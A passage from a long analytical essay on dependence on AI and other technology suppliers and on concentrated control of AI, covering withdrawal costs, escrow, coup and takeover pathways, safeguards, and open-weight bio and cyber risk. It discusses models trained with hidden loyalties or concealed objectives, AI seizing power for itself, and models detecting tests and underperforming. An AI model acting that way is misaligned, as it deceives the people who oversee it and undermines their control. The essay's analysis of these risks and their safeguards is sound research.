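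*Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Mestre has decided to stop using Claude. That protects his future work, but he can't take back what he has already shared. Other biologists may hesitate to give their best ideas to a supplier that opened its own biology laboratory in 2026. The dispute therefore matters commercially for Anthropic even if its account is entirely correct.

### When is dependence harmful?

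When a company withdraws a service, the loss to a user depends largely on timing. Let *v* be the value of the service per month, *r* the months a user needs to get a replacement working, *n* the months the old service keeps running after the announcement, and *s* the one-off cost of switching. Then roughly

loss = v × max(0, r − n) + s

Suppose a laboratory gets $20,000 of value a month from an AI model, and replacing it would take three months and cost $15,000. If the laboratory gets one month's notice, it goes two months without a model and loses $55,000 in total, compared with only the $15,000 replacement cost if it gets three months' notice.

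AlphaFold's users have lost almost nothing because the old service is still running and they have replacements ready. Argus II users are at the other extreme. No other company made a compatible processor, so *r* had no limit, and a longer notice period would only have delayed the loss. For an implant, *s* can include brain or eye surgery as well as financial cost.

The formula leaves out harm from information that users have handed over. Emerson argued that power comes from dependence, but a company can keep power over customers after they leave. 23andMe, for example, could still sell the DNA data of someone who hadn't used the site for years. The harm depends on how sensitive the information is, whether the person can delete it, and whether the holder's interests have changed since the person shared it. Notice helps only if the person can act on it, for example by deleting a file before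 the sale.

### Which duties would have helped?

AlphaFold is the strongest example in favour of publishing code, data and trained parameters. Publication worked there because thousands of scientists could use the material and several organisations could pay for the computing. It would do less for 350 people with an eye implant, who also need spare parts and someone legally responsible for repairs. It can still help with simpler products. When Embodied, which made an $800 companion robot for children, closed around the end of 2024, it released software that let families run the robot from a home computer instead of the company's servers. The main drawback for a company is losing trade secrets, and publishing some AI models would also expose the public to a risk of misuse.

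Escrow avoids most of that problem. A third party keeps the source code, designs and passwords secret, and releases them only if a stated event happens, such as bankruptcy. Business customers often negotiate this for important software and usually pay the small fees. American bankruptcy law lets a customer with a licence keep using the software if the bankrupt owner abandons the contract, and it also protects related escrow agreements. Patients don't normally negotiate such contracts, so a regulator would have to make escrow a condition of approving an implant. Even then, the files would help patients only if someone was willing to use them. An escrow agent could have released the Argus II designs in 2020, but few manufacturers would set up a production line for 350 customers.

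If ten engineers and technicians, with parts, cost $2 million a year, supporting a device for 20 years would take a fund of about $30 million today, earning 3% a year. That is about $85,000 for each Argus II user, more than half the price of the device. With 10,000 users, it would be only $3,000 each. Requiring every small company to save the full amount would stop some useful implants from reaching patients. An insurance pool would be cheaper. If one manufacturer in five failed, the average contribution for a device like the Argus II would fall to about $17,000 per user, plus the costs of running the pool. Manufacturers would pay first and pass much of the cost on to health insurers and patients.

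American companies in other industries already have to do this. Nuclear plant owners must set aside money to dismantle their reactors, and coal companies must guarantee the cost of restoring mined land. Some states accepted a large coal company's own promise as the guarantee, which looked unwise when several of these companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. An implant fund should therefore be out of reach of the manufacturer and its creditors.

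The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, requires sponsors and researchers to arrange before a clinical trial for participants to keep receiving treatments they still need. The declaration isn't itself a law, and this requirement applies only if the trial has found the treatment beneficial and reasonably safe. A company that fails halfway through a trial may never produce that evidence, so the rule might not cover people like Leggett. American regulators can approve an implant even if its maker has no fund for long-term support.

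Data portability is more widely established. EU law gives people a right to receive the data they have provided in a usable format, and California law gives a similar right. Under the EU's Data Act, cloud providers can't require more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. They must help with the move, and from January 2027 they can't charge for switching. Providers pay for most of this directly, though they may raise prices. Portability helps a laboratory with ordinary files most and someone with an implant least, because the person with the implant has nowhere to take the data. The provider also still has the original copy, so portability has to come with a right to deletion.

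American bankruptcy law gives users some protection when a bankrupt company sells their data. If the sale would break the company's privacy policy, the court has to appoint an ombudsman and consider the likely harm to users before approving it. But the ombudsman only advises, and the judge doesn't have to ask users for consent. A stricter rule could require the buyer to keep the old privacy promises and give users 60 days to delete their data. Creditors would pay for this through a lower sale price. That seems fair, since the company collected the data under those promises, though some creditors may be people the company harmed.

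Giving notice is the cheapest duty for a healthy company to meet. Since January 2025, EU law has required manufacturers to give six months' warning before they stop supplying a medical device if the interruption could cause serious harm. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI gave no such warning when it replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, but it restored the model for paying users within days after they complained. A gradual withdrawal can also be kinder when people have become attached to a product. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* recounts that Character.AI stopped minors from having open-ended chats with its bots in 2025. The company first reduced their chat time over several weeks. However, a bankrupt company may not be able to pay its staff for six more months, so a notice period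 for an implant is reliable only if there is a fund to pay for it.

None of these duties would settle the Copenhagen dispute. Mestre could already export his chats and move to another model, but he has no way to find out who or what has used his chats. An AI company that does research in its customers' fields could keep a tamper-proof record of access to their data, including any use in training, and let an independent auditor inspect it when a customer raises a credible concern. Hospitals already keep similar logs of who opens a patient's file. The AI company should pay for the record, since it chose to enter the field and would gain from being able to prove it had kept its word.

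## Could concentrated control lead to a catastrophe?

Second Sight affected about 350 people when it stopped supporting its eye implant. A catastrophe would be far larger and harder to undo. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but recovery is possible, and existential if humanity could never recover its potential.

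Three arguments link concentrated control of AI to catastrophe. A few insiders could use AI to seize power, a company or country could turn a small lead into permanent dominance, or people could gradually lose influence because institutions no longer need their work. Each argument depends on a different premise, so evidence for one does little to support the others.

### Seizing power with fewer people

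Anyone who wants to take over a government needs a lot of help. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. Even established dictators rely on supporters who may desert them, as MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

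Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check in three ways:

- Political or military leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them.
- The head of an AI developer could give a model a hidden loyalty, and governments and companies could then adopt the model without knowing about it.
- A few people could have sole use of a model that is far better than any other at strategy, persuasion or cyberattack.

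A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. Suppose each person who learns of a plot has a 5% chance of refusing to take part or reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* people does so is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each person in a plot independently had a 5% chance of refusing to take part, the chance of at least one refusal would be 99.4% with 100 people and 23% with five. The exact figures are unreliable, because real conspirators choose people they trust and one refusal often encourages others. But replacing 95 of the 100 people with obedient software would clearly make a plot safer for its leaders.

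Employees have a similar power over companies, as staff showed when they opposed Google's Pentagon contract and Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI. A lab in which AI did most of the research could ignore such pressure.

Outsiders might not know that a lab had reached this point. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) examine internal deployment, in which an AI system is available only within the organisation that developed it. A lab has good reason to deploy its best model this way, to speed up its own research without competitors learning about the model. But outsiders can't test the model as they could if it were on sale. Stix and colleagues warn that a company could build up power unnoticed in this way and eventually disrupt democratic institutions. They present this as a scenario, and no company is known to have done it.

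The argument assumes that AI will be able to do the work of the people it replaces and will obey the plotters. The second assumption is less certain, because a model trained to refuse illegal orders could stop a coup as the Soviet troops did. A lot therefore depends on who can change the model's training and instructions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* adds that plotters would have to trust the AI to take power for them without human staff to supervise it. If the AI had aims of its own, the plotters would have made it much easier for the AI to take power for itself.

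An AI company has no army, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how much pressure a government can put on one. For now, officials who already command armed forces seem a greater danger than a chief executive acting alone, though that could change if the armed forces came to rely on one company's models.

### Making a small lead permanent

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that the total cognitive work AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. A company or country with a slight lead at the start of this acceleration might end up far ahead, depending on how growth works.

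Under exponential growth, the growth rate doesn't depend on size. If a leader starts at 1.1 and a follower at 1.0, and both double every twenty years, the leader will still be 10% ahead after a century. But if AI output can pay for more AI labour, which produces more output, the growth rate itself may rise. A simple equation for this is

dx/dt = x²

Here *x* is the size of an economy, and its growth rate is proportional to its size. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Starting from a size of x₀, the solution is

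x(t) = x₀ / (1 − x₀t)

| Time *t* | Leader | Follower | Leader's size relative to follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 times |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 times |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 times |

If the follower's economy grows by 3% a year at the start, *t* = 0.9 corresponds to 30 years. After about 27 years the leader is still less than twice the follower's size, but three years later it is eleven times as large.

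However, the follower always reaches each level about three years after the leader does. The gap in size widens only because the leader grows so much in three years. If growth eventually hits a limit, the follower will reach the same limit about three years later, unless the leader has used that time to stop it.

The delay can be much shorter in AI, where the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly three to seven months. A six-month lead would make the leader eleven times as large as the follower only if the leader doubled in size about every seven and a half weeks. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which uses an equation of the same form, describes doubling times of a few weeks as plausible at the limits of technology. It also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth dramatically.

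The leader would therefore have to act to make its lead permanent. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it could buy up scarce minerals and sites for power stations, file patents on an enormous scale, or use its temporary influence to shape regulation in its favour. Later it could try to lock in its values by using AI officials, which could be copied unchanged for as long as it wanted, so it wouldn't have to win the loyalty of each new generation as a human regime does. This argument depends on growth accelerating for long enough and on others being unable to catch up before the leader blocks them.

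The equation gives the leader an infinite economy at *t* = 0.91, which is impossible, and this is the most basic of several reasons to doubt that real growth would follow it. Energy, factories, raw materials or slow experiments would limit growth before then. If they did so early, the lead might stay small.

History gives mixed evidence on whether growth can keep speeding up. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, describes how growth accelerated over the very long run because larger populations produced more ideas, which in turn fed larger populations. That loop weakened in the last century because people in most of the world had fewer children as they grew richer. AI could restore it, since a company can add computers faster than a country can raise workers, but the earlier loop also looked self-sustaining until people's behaviour changed.

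Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if other countries traded among themselves, their combined economy would be larger and would grow faster. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. It thinks the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. It estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The leader would also have to manage without foreign suppliers such as ASML, at least for a while. In Forethought's example, output falls to a third in the short run, which a government might accept if it expected to recover within weeks.

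The strongest objection is probably that others would copy the leader's technology, and Forethought finds this objection the most convincing. Copying a discovery is easier than making it, and companies in the leading country would compete to sell their technology abroad. *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes how imitation eroded Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors, and discusses whether an AI lead might compound instead. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Forethought's essay thinks it might, because people would still leak and copy ideas at an ordinary human pace even if the leader progressed a hundred times faster than normal.

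This reply works better for a secretive leader than for one that sells its models. It also assumes that followers have no capable AI of their own to help them copy. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. It considers a single company less likely than a country to manage this, but still calls the possibility "strikingly plausible".

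### Losing influence gradually

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe that could happen without a plot or a sudden leap in technology. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. A less obvious reason is that these systems have always needed human labour and thought. For example, a government that lets its people starve loses taxpayers and soldiers, regardless of its constitution.

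The argument then runs as follows:

1. AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most work, and competition pushes companies and governments to use it.
2. Wages make up a shrinking share of income, so people have less weight as workers and consumers. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%.
3. Governments get more of their revenue from AI profits and less from taxes on workers, so they have less reason to listen to citizens.
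4. Companies that gain from these changes use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the changes harder to reverse.
5. People eventually lose the ability to direct resources or institutions, even to meet their basic needs.

People could become richer during much of this process. Suppose national income grows from 100 to 1,000 while labour's share falls from 60% to 10%. Workers' total income rises from 60 to 100, while all other income rises from 40 to 900. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Under absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land, energy and materials, and many people could no longer afford necessities.

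It is questionable whether people would lose political power once institutions no longer needed their labour. Oil states are a partial test because their governments can fund themselves with revenue that takes few workers to produce. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that countries dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when the public loses one source of bargaining power, although Norway's government still needs Norwegians to run its schools, courts and army.

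This argument doesn't depend on concentrated ownership, because ten thousand AI companies competing fiercely could replace workers as fast as five could, or faster. Concentration matters more at the fourth step, because a few very profitable companies can organise political pressure more easily than thousands of small ones. It also affects who receives the 900. If most households owned shares in AI businesses, they could lose their wages and still keep much of their economic power.

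### Would biotechnology or enhancement add another pathway?

None of the three arguments requires control of biotechnology or human enhancement. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention longer healthy lives as a benefit of rapid progress, not as a source of power. Control of these technologies might still make things worse.

The most obvious risk is that life extension would stop rulers from dying of old age. Death forces even the most secure dictatorship to choose a new leader, who may change course. But it rarely ends the dictatorship. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases. A longer-lived ruler would therefore matter more for personal decisions, such as whether to start a war, than for the survival of the regime.

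A company or government could also control a treatment that people had to keep taking to stay young, and threaten to withhold it from opponents. That would be an extreme form of the dependence that implant users already face. The threat would only work if the treatment was effective, others couldn't copy it, and officials were willing to let its owner withhold it from opponents.

An inherited advantage in ability seems even less likely to produce sudden dominance. The likely gain from choosing among embryos is small, and the children would take two decades to grow up, while a lead in AI may last only months. Enhancement could make an existing elite harder to remove, but the argument that it could cause a catastrophe on its own is much more speculative than the three arguments about AI.

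### What did 272 experts think?

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

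For each risk they knew well, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies carried on as before and once assuming practical, cost-effective safeguards. Eighty of them claimed expertise in what the study calls power centralisation.

| Measure | Result for power centralisation |
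|---|---|
| Average severity, without new safeguards | 3.47 out of 5 (fourth of 24 risks) |
| Chance of catastrophic harm, without new safeguards | 18% (95% interval 12–25%) |
| Chance of catastrophic harm, with practical safeguards | 11% |
| Experts naming it among their top three concerns | 23.5% (second, behind weapons and cyberattacks) |

The differences behind the ranking are small. The three risks above power centralisation all scored 3.49, only 0.02 higher on a five-point scale. The 18% figure also covers more than the chance that someone seizes power, because the study's definition of this risk included an unfair distribution of benefits and greater inequality. Its definition of a catastrophe ranged from a global "authoritarian lock-in" to a financial loss of $100 billion, slightly more than Anthropic raised in its share offering.

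The written comments show that experts had different things in mind. One noted that the ten largest companies made up 38% of the S&P 500, an index of American shares. Another feared that poorer countries would fall behind, and a third expected large firms to squeeze out AI startups. Any of these outcomes could be serious without being a coup.

Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, and that power centralisation was among the more disputed risks because there is no historical record to guide estimates. The 12–25% interval describes uncertainty about the group's average, so individual answers would have varied much more.

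The panel may also have leaned towards concern, because people who study a risk tend to take it seriously. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. Forecasters in tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but the tournaments typically used a much stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths. The study is good evidence that many specialists consider concentrated power one of the main risks of AI, but weak evidence of how likely any of the three pathways is.

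### Why would correction fail?

The main objection to all three arguments is that concentrated control need not lead to catastrophe. Societies have broken up monopolies, voted out governments and overthrown dictators. Anyone who argues that the harm would be permanent has to explain why no similar remedy would work this time.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that each step towards that outcome needs its own evidence. Evidence that people have handed decisions to AI doesn't show that they can't take them back. They consider disempowerment permanent only when no realistic way of restoring human influence remains.

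The probability of a catastrophe depends heavily on how many steps lead to it. If a pathway has five steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the probability of the whole pathway is 33%. At 50% per step, it is 3%. Few people could say with confidence whether 80% or 50% is closer for steps that have never happened. The total probability would be higher if several pathways led to the same outcome.

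Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a similar criticism of gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues. Jedlička argues that in these scenarios each change reinforces the next and meets little resistance, whereas real societies contain conflict. People who expect to lose their jobs or influence organise, possibly well before the technology arrives. Just as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval that changes how people build and use it.

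This is a fair criticism of any scenario presented as the natural course of events, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice the process and stop it. They argue that those who resisted would lose out to competitors, and that economic, political and cultural pressures would reinforce one another. For instance, if a country limited AI to protect jobs, its companies might lose business to companies in a country that didn't.

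Recent events support Jedlička's view. AI companies' campaign groups did poorly in the 2026 American elections, and a court set aside one of the government's two designations of Anthropic. But both happened while companies still needed staff, governments needed taxpayers and courts could count on officials to obey them. The three arguments are about what happens when those conditions no longer hold, so these successes offer only limited reassurance.

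Correction would fail for a different reason in each case. After a coup, loyal AI systems would be doing the work of people who might have resisted. A permanent leader would have closed off the resources that rivals needed. In the gradual case, people would still have votes and money, but these would have less and less influence. The coup argument seems the most complete because it includes both a check that has worked many times and a way AI could remove it. The growth argument for a permanent leader depends most on untested economic assumptions, while the gradual argument depends most on how governments would behave if they no longer needed their citizens' work.

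### Safeguards for each pathway

Most of the proposed safeguards aim to prevent insiders from seizing power. They do less about the other two dangers.

| Safeguard | Seizure by insiders | Permanent lead | Gradual loss of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of internal use | Reveals new capabilities and who can use them | Gives others time to respond | Shows where AI has replaced human decisions |
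| Shared authorisation | Stops one person or faction acting alone | Little effect if the whole group wants to dominate | Keeps some people in charge, at a cost |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Can find a model that secretly serves someone | Little effect | Little effect |
| Whistleblower protection | Makes secret plans riskier | Can expose plans to shut out rivals | Little effect, since the process is mostly public |

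Stix and colleagues recommend that labs describe a powerful model's abilities, test results and safety measures to selected staff and government agencies before using it internally. Regulators may not always need a new law to require this. The team examined more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union and found that in most cases the word "deploy" could cover internal use.

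Disclosure to the government may not prevent misuse of AI if the people planning it are in the government. Reports should therefore also go to people whom the head of government can't dismiss, such as a legislative committee with members from several parties. Publishing everything would be safer in this respect, but it would help competitors and could expose security flaws.

Shared authorisation means that nobody can use the most powerful systems for sensitive purposes, or change their basic instructions, unless others agree. Stix and colleagues propose different levels of access according to need, a team to monitor internal use and a separate board to oversee it. There is a precedent in biology, where people in the United States need government clearance to work with the most dangerous pathogens.

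A rule that requires more than one person's consent has to bind the person at the top. American nuclear crews work under a two-person rule, but the president can order a launch without anyone else's consent. The people who must agree also need to be independent of one another. At Anthropic, four co-founders must agree on how to vote their special share. This limits any one of them, but it is a much weaker limit on a group of close colleagues.

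An audit for hidden loyalties looks for signs that someone has trained a model to favour a particular person or group while it appears to serve everyone. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim, though not loyalty to a person, and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded. The fourth could only use the model as a customer would, and it failed. Outside auditors would therefore probably need much more access than customers have. Even then, a skilled insider might hide a loyalty better than these researchers hid their model's aim.

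Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If an audit missed a hidden loyalty in one model, the others could still limit the damage. Models trained on similar data might share some faults, but they are unlikely to share a secret loyalty to one company's chief executive.

Whistleblower protection makes people more willing to report wrongdoing. In the earlier calculation, five people with a 5% chance each of refusing or reporting gave a 23% chance that at least one would do so. If legal protection and a trusted place to report raised each person's chance to 20%, the chance that at least one would act would be 67%. California's SB 53 already protects some employees of large AI developers. But protection can't help if only the plotters know about the plot, so a lab that hands sensitive work to AI should keep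 enough people involved to notice misuse.

Preventing a permanent lead also requires action outside the company. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. The current supply chain helps a little, since an American leader would need Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. That protection would disappear if AI let the leader build replacements for both.

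The gradual loss of influence is the hardest risk to address with these safeguards, because it can happen without anyone breaking a rule. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping it, but they call for ways to measure how much influence people have lost. A government could start with figures it mostly already has, such as labour's share of income and the proportion of tax revenue that comes from wages. It could also count the official decisions that no person reviews. If the first two fell steadily while the third rose, voters would have some warning while they could still change policy by voting.

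## Would it be safer to spread control more widely?

Some safeguards against a takeover, such as buying critical systems from independent suppliers, require several developers to have capable models. Safeguards against misuse often require fewer, because a dangerous ability is easier to guard when few people have it. Spreading control more widely therefore lowers some risks and raises others.

### Two arguments

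The argument for concentration runs as follows:

1. Dangerous biological and cyber abilities are easier to restrict if few organisations have them.
2. A race is easier to slow if few developers are in it.
3. Governments can inspect a few companies more thoroughly than hundreds.
4. Concentrated control is therefore safer.

The argument for dispersal reaches the opposite conclusion:

1. If many people have capable AI, no single group can dominate the rest.
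2. Separate developers make different mistakes, so one error doesn't affect everyone.
3. Outsiders can check what developers claim about their models.
4. Dispersed control is therefore safer.

All six premises could be true at once, because the first argument is mostly about misuse by outsiders and the second about abuse and error by insiders. But each premise has its own weakness.

Restricting powerful models to fewer developers lowers the chance that one of them releases a dangerous model. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance per year of doing so. The chance of at least one such release is 14% with three developers and 40% with ten. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) called this the unilateralist's curse, because when any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. However, a restriction by a few American companies lasts only until someone else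 catches up, and open-weight models do so within months. Even a short delay can be useful. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests AI models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the delay as time for defenders with the best closed models to prepare before attackers get similar ones.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the case for and against merging all Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. A merger would reduce racing among Western companies, but China might respond by merging its own projects and speeding up. On the other hand, pooling chips could give the United States a larger lead, and so more time to slow down at a dangerous moment. Forethought warns that politicians might find it hard to use that time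 if they had justified the merger as a way to beat China.

When inspectors oversee only one or two companies, they may come to rely on those companies' staff for expertise, and few rivals have the skill and motive to expose a false claim. But inspectors could not examine hundreds of developers closely, so most would go unchecked.

Publishing a model's weights takes away the developer's power to decide who may use it, but doesn't give anyone the computing power to run it. Beam, an open-weight model from the American startup Reflection, has 501 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary home computer. A large cloud company can also run many more copies than a university can.

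Suppose ten hospitals use unrelated models, each with a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year. The chance that all ten fail in the same year is negligible, but if they share one model with the same failure rate, it is 1%. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but patients can go to another hospital only if the hospitals don't all fail at once.

Many owners may still use the same few models, though. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that flaws in a popular base model spread to the products built on it, and that nobody can push a repair to every copy. Sienicki and Sienicki raise the same concern about institutions that share models. Users of open weights can at least repair their own copies, and no supplier can break every copy with one bad update.

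Open weights let outsiders check some things about a model, but not everything, because they usually come without the training data. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published by the American AI lab Thinking Machines, says researchers learned how shallow many safeguards are only because they could study open weights. A company could instead show a closed model to selected auditors, which avoids the risks of publication but lets the company choose who checks its work.

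### Have open models added to biological risk?

Uplift is the extra ability a person gets from a model compared with other available help. Refusals offer little protection in an open model because users can retrain it to comply. Developers therefore try to test the most dangerous version someone else could make.

Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI deliberately maximised one model's biological and cyber abilities and compared it with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The altered model was at most slightly ahead of them in biology, and it remained behind OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company didn't rate as high-risk. OpenAI didn't retrain the competing open models in the same way, so the comparison may overstate even this small lead.

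On one measure, closed models had little advantage left over open ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Thinking Machines later tested its Inkling models, hired four outside organisations to test them, and retrained versions to comply with harmful requests. It found no material increase in risk over existing open models.

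Reflection also ran a trial with 20 people who had no scientific education beyond school, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Each had five hours to write a hypothetical plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Moonshot's Kimi K3, and an expert marked the plans against 14 criteria.

| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants scoring zero | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
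| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Average score | 0.4 | 6.6 |

One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial is too weak to show this because it was very small, involved no laboratory work and had no group working without AI. The median is also a poor measure of this danger, because one successful attacker in ten would be enough.

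*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a better-designed trial, though it was not specifically about open weights. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet while carrying out real laboratory tasks. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core sequence. The AI group did better on most individual tasks, but not by enough to rule out chance.

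*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds a similar pattern for AI models in general, with large gains in information but low and uncertain gains across the full process of causing harm. Models may also detect a test and underperform, which would make the measured gains too low.

The evidence so far doesn't show that open weights have added much to biological risk. It is less reassuring about future releases, because OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Reflection all mainly assessed whether a model was much more dangerous than those already available. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can accumulate. If each release were 5% more dangerous than the last, every one might pass, but the tenth would be 63% more dangerous than the starting point.

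Removing hazardous material before training is one of the more durable safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained this way resisted malicious retraining much better than models patched afterwards. Removal doesn't help if a user can supply the missing information.

### Attackers and defenders

The evidence of added risk is stronger in cybersecurity. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and a simulated attack on a company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the short tasks and got as far through the network as the older Opus 4.5. A full attempt at the network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either Claude model. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real attack on a well-protected company would be harder.

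AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known browser flaws into working attacks. According to The Decoder, CAISI reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The gap soon narrowed, and in September an American developer reported that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general sale only five months earlier.

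Criminals have used such models. In the autumn of 2026, hackers broke into at least seven South Korean financial institutions and exposed the data of at least 68,000 people (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). The security company CrowdStrike found that the attacker had used the open models GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, but also xAI's Grok 4.6 and Anthropic's Claude Code (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*). The case doesn't show whether the attack would have failed without the open models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also calls it unclear how much risk open weights add compared with closed ones.

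Defenders also gain from open models. The security firms Graphistry and Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). A bank can run such a model on its own machines without sending sensitive records to a supplier. Thinking Machines notes that the winners of a US government contest in automated software repair had fine-tuned a model for the job. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program but isn't on Anthropic's list for vetted access can now download GLM-5.3.

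Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends largely on how fast people install fixes. Finding a flaw helps an attacker immediately, but it helps a defender only once the fix reaches users, and some old equipment never gets one.

### One project, several companies or open release?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively favours a project run by several governments and includes a draft treaty. Dario Amodei's proposals would keep several companies but regulate the most advanced ones. Reflection argues for open weights so that the benefits of frontier AI reach many people instead of a few. Mark Zuckerberg made a similar case in 2024, but a year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what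 it released.

| Arrangement | Advocate | Restricts dangerous abilities | Prevents domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| One national project | US-China Commission | Only in countries that take part | Weakly, through rules the project might drop |
| One international project | Forethought, tentatively | Best, if China joins | Depends on how governments share control |
| Several regulated companies | Amodei | For some months | Partly, since rivals remain |
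| Broad open release | Reflection | Hardly at all | Best, though compute stays concentrated |

Forethought makes a strong case against a single Western AI project. The project would have no Western rival able to expose misconduct, would probably give outsiders less access to advanced AI and would work closely with one government. Its designers could limit its powers and let other companies sell access to its models. But the project might later withdraw that access because, unlike competing companies, it wouldn't need to sell its models to survive. Security could be better or worse, since a single project would have fewer systems to protect but would attract more serious attacks. Forethought's best guess is that centralising would be harmful overall, though it is very unsure.

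Progress in China has since weakened the case for centralising. A single Western project couldn't stop Chinese developers from publishing models a few months behind its own, so it would create the full danger of concentrated power while restricting access only briefly. An international project that included China could restrict access more, but it might have no outside rival. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes this research as unfinished, with no current plans to continue it.

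Several regulated companies, with open models some months behind them, therefore look like the best of these arrangements for now. This arrangement would be a poor one if a new model could help someone kill millions of people, because a few months' delay before open models could do the same would be far too short.

### Dependence on Chinese open models

Moving control away from American companies can give some of it to companies in other countries. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American infrastructure, and that its AI assistant handles about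 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day.

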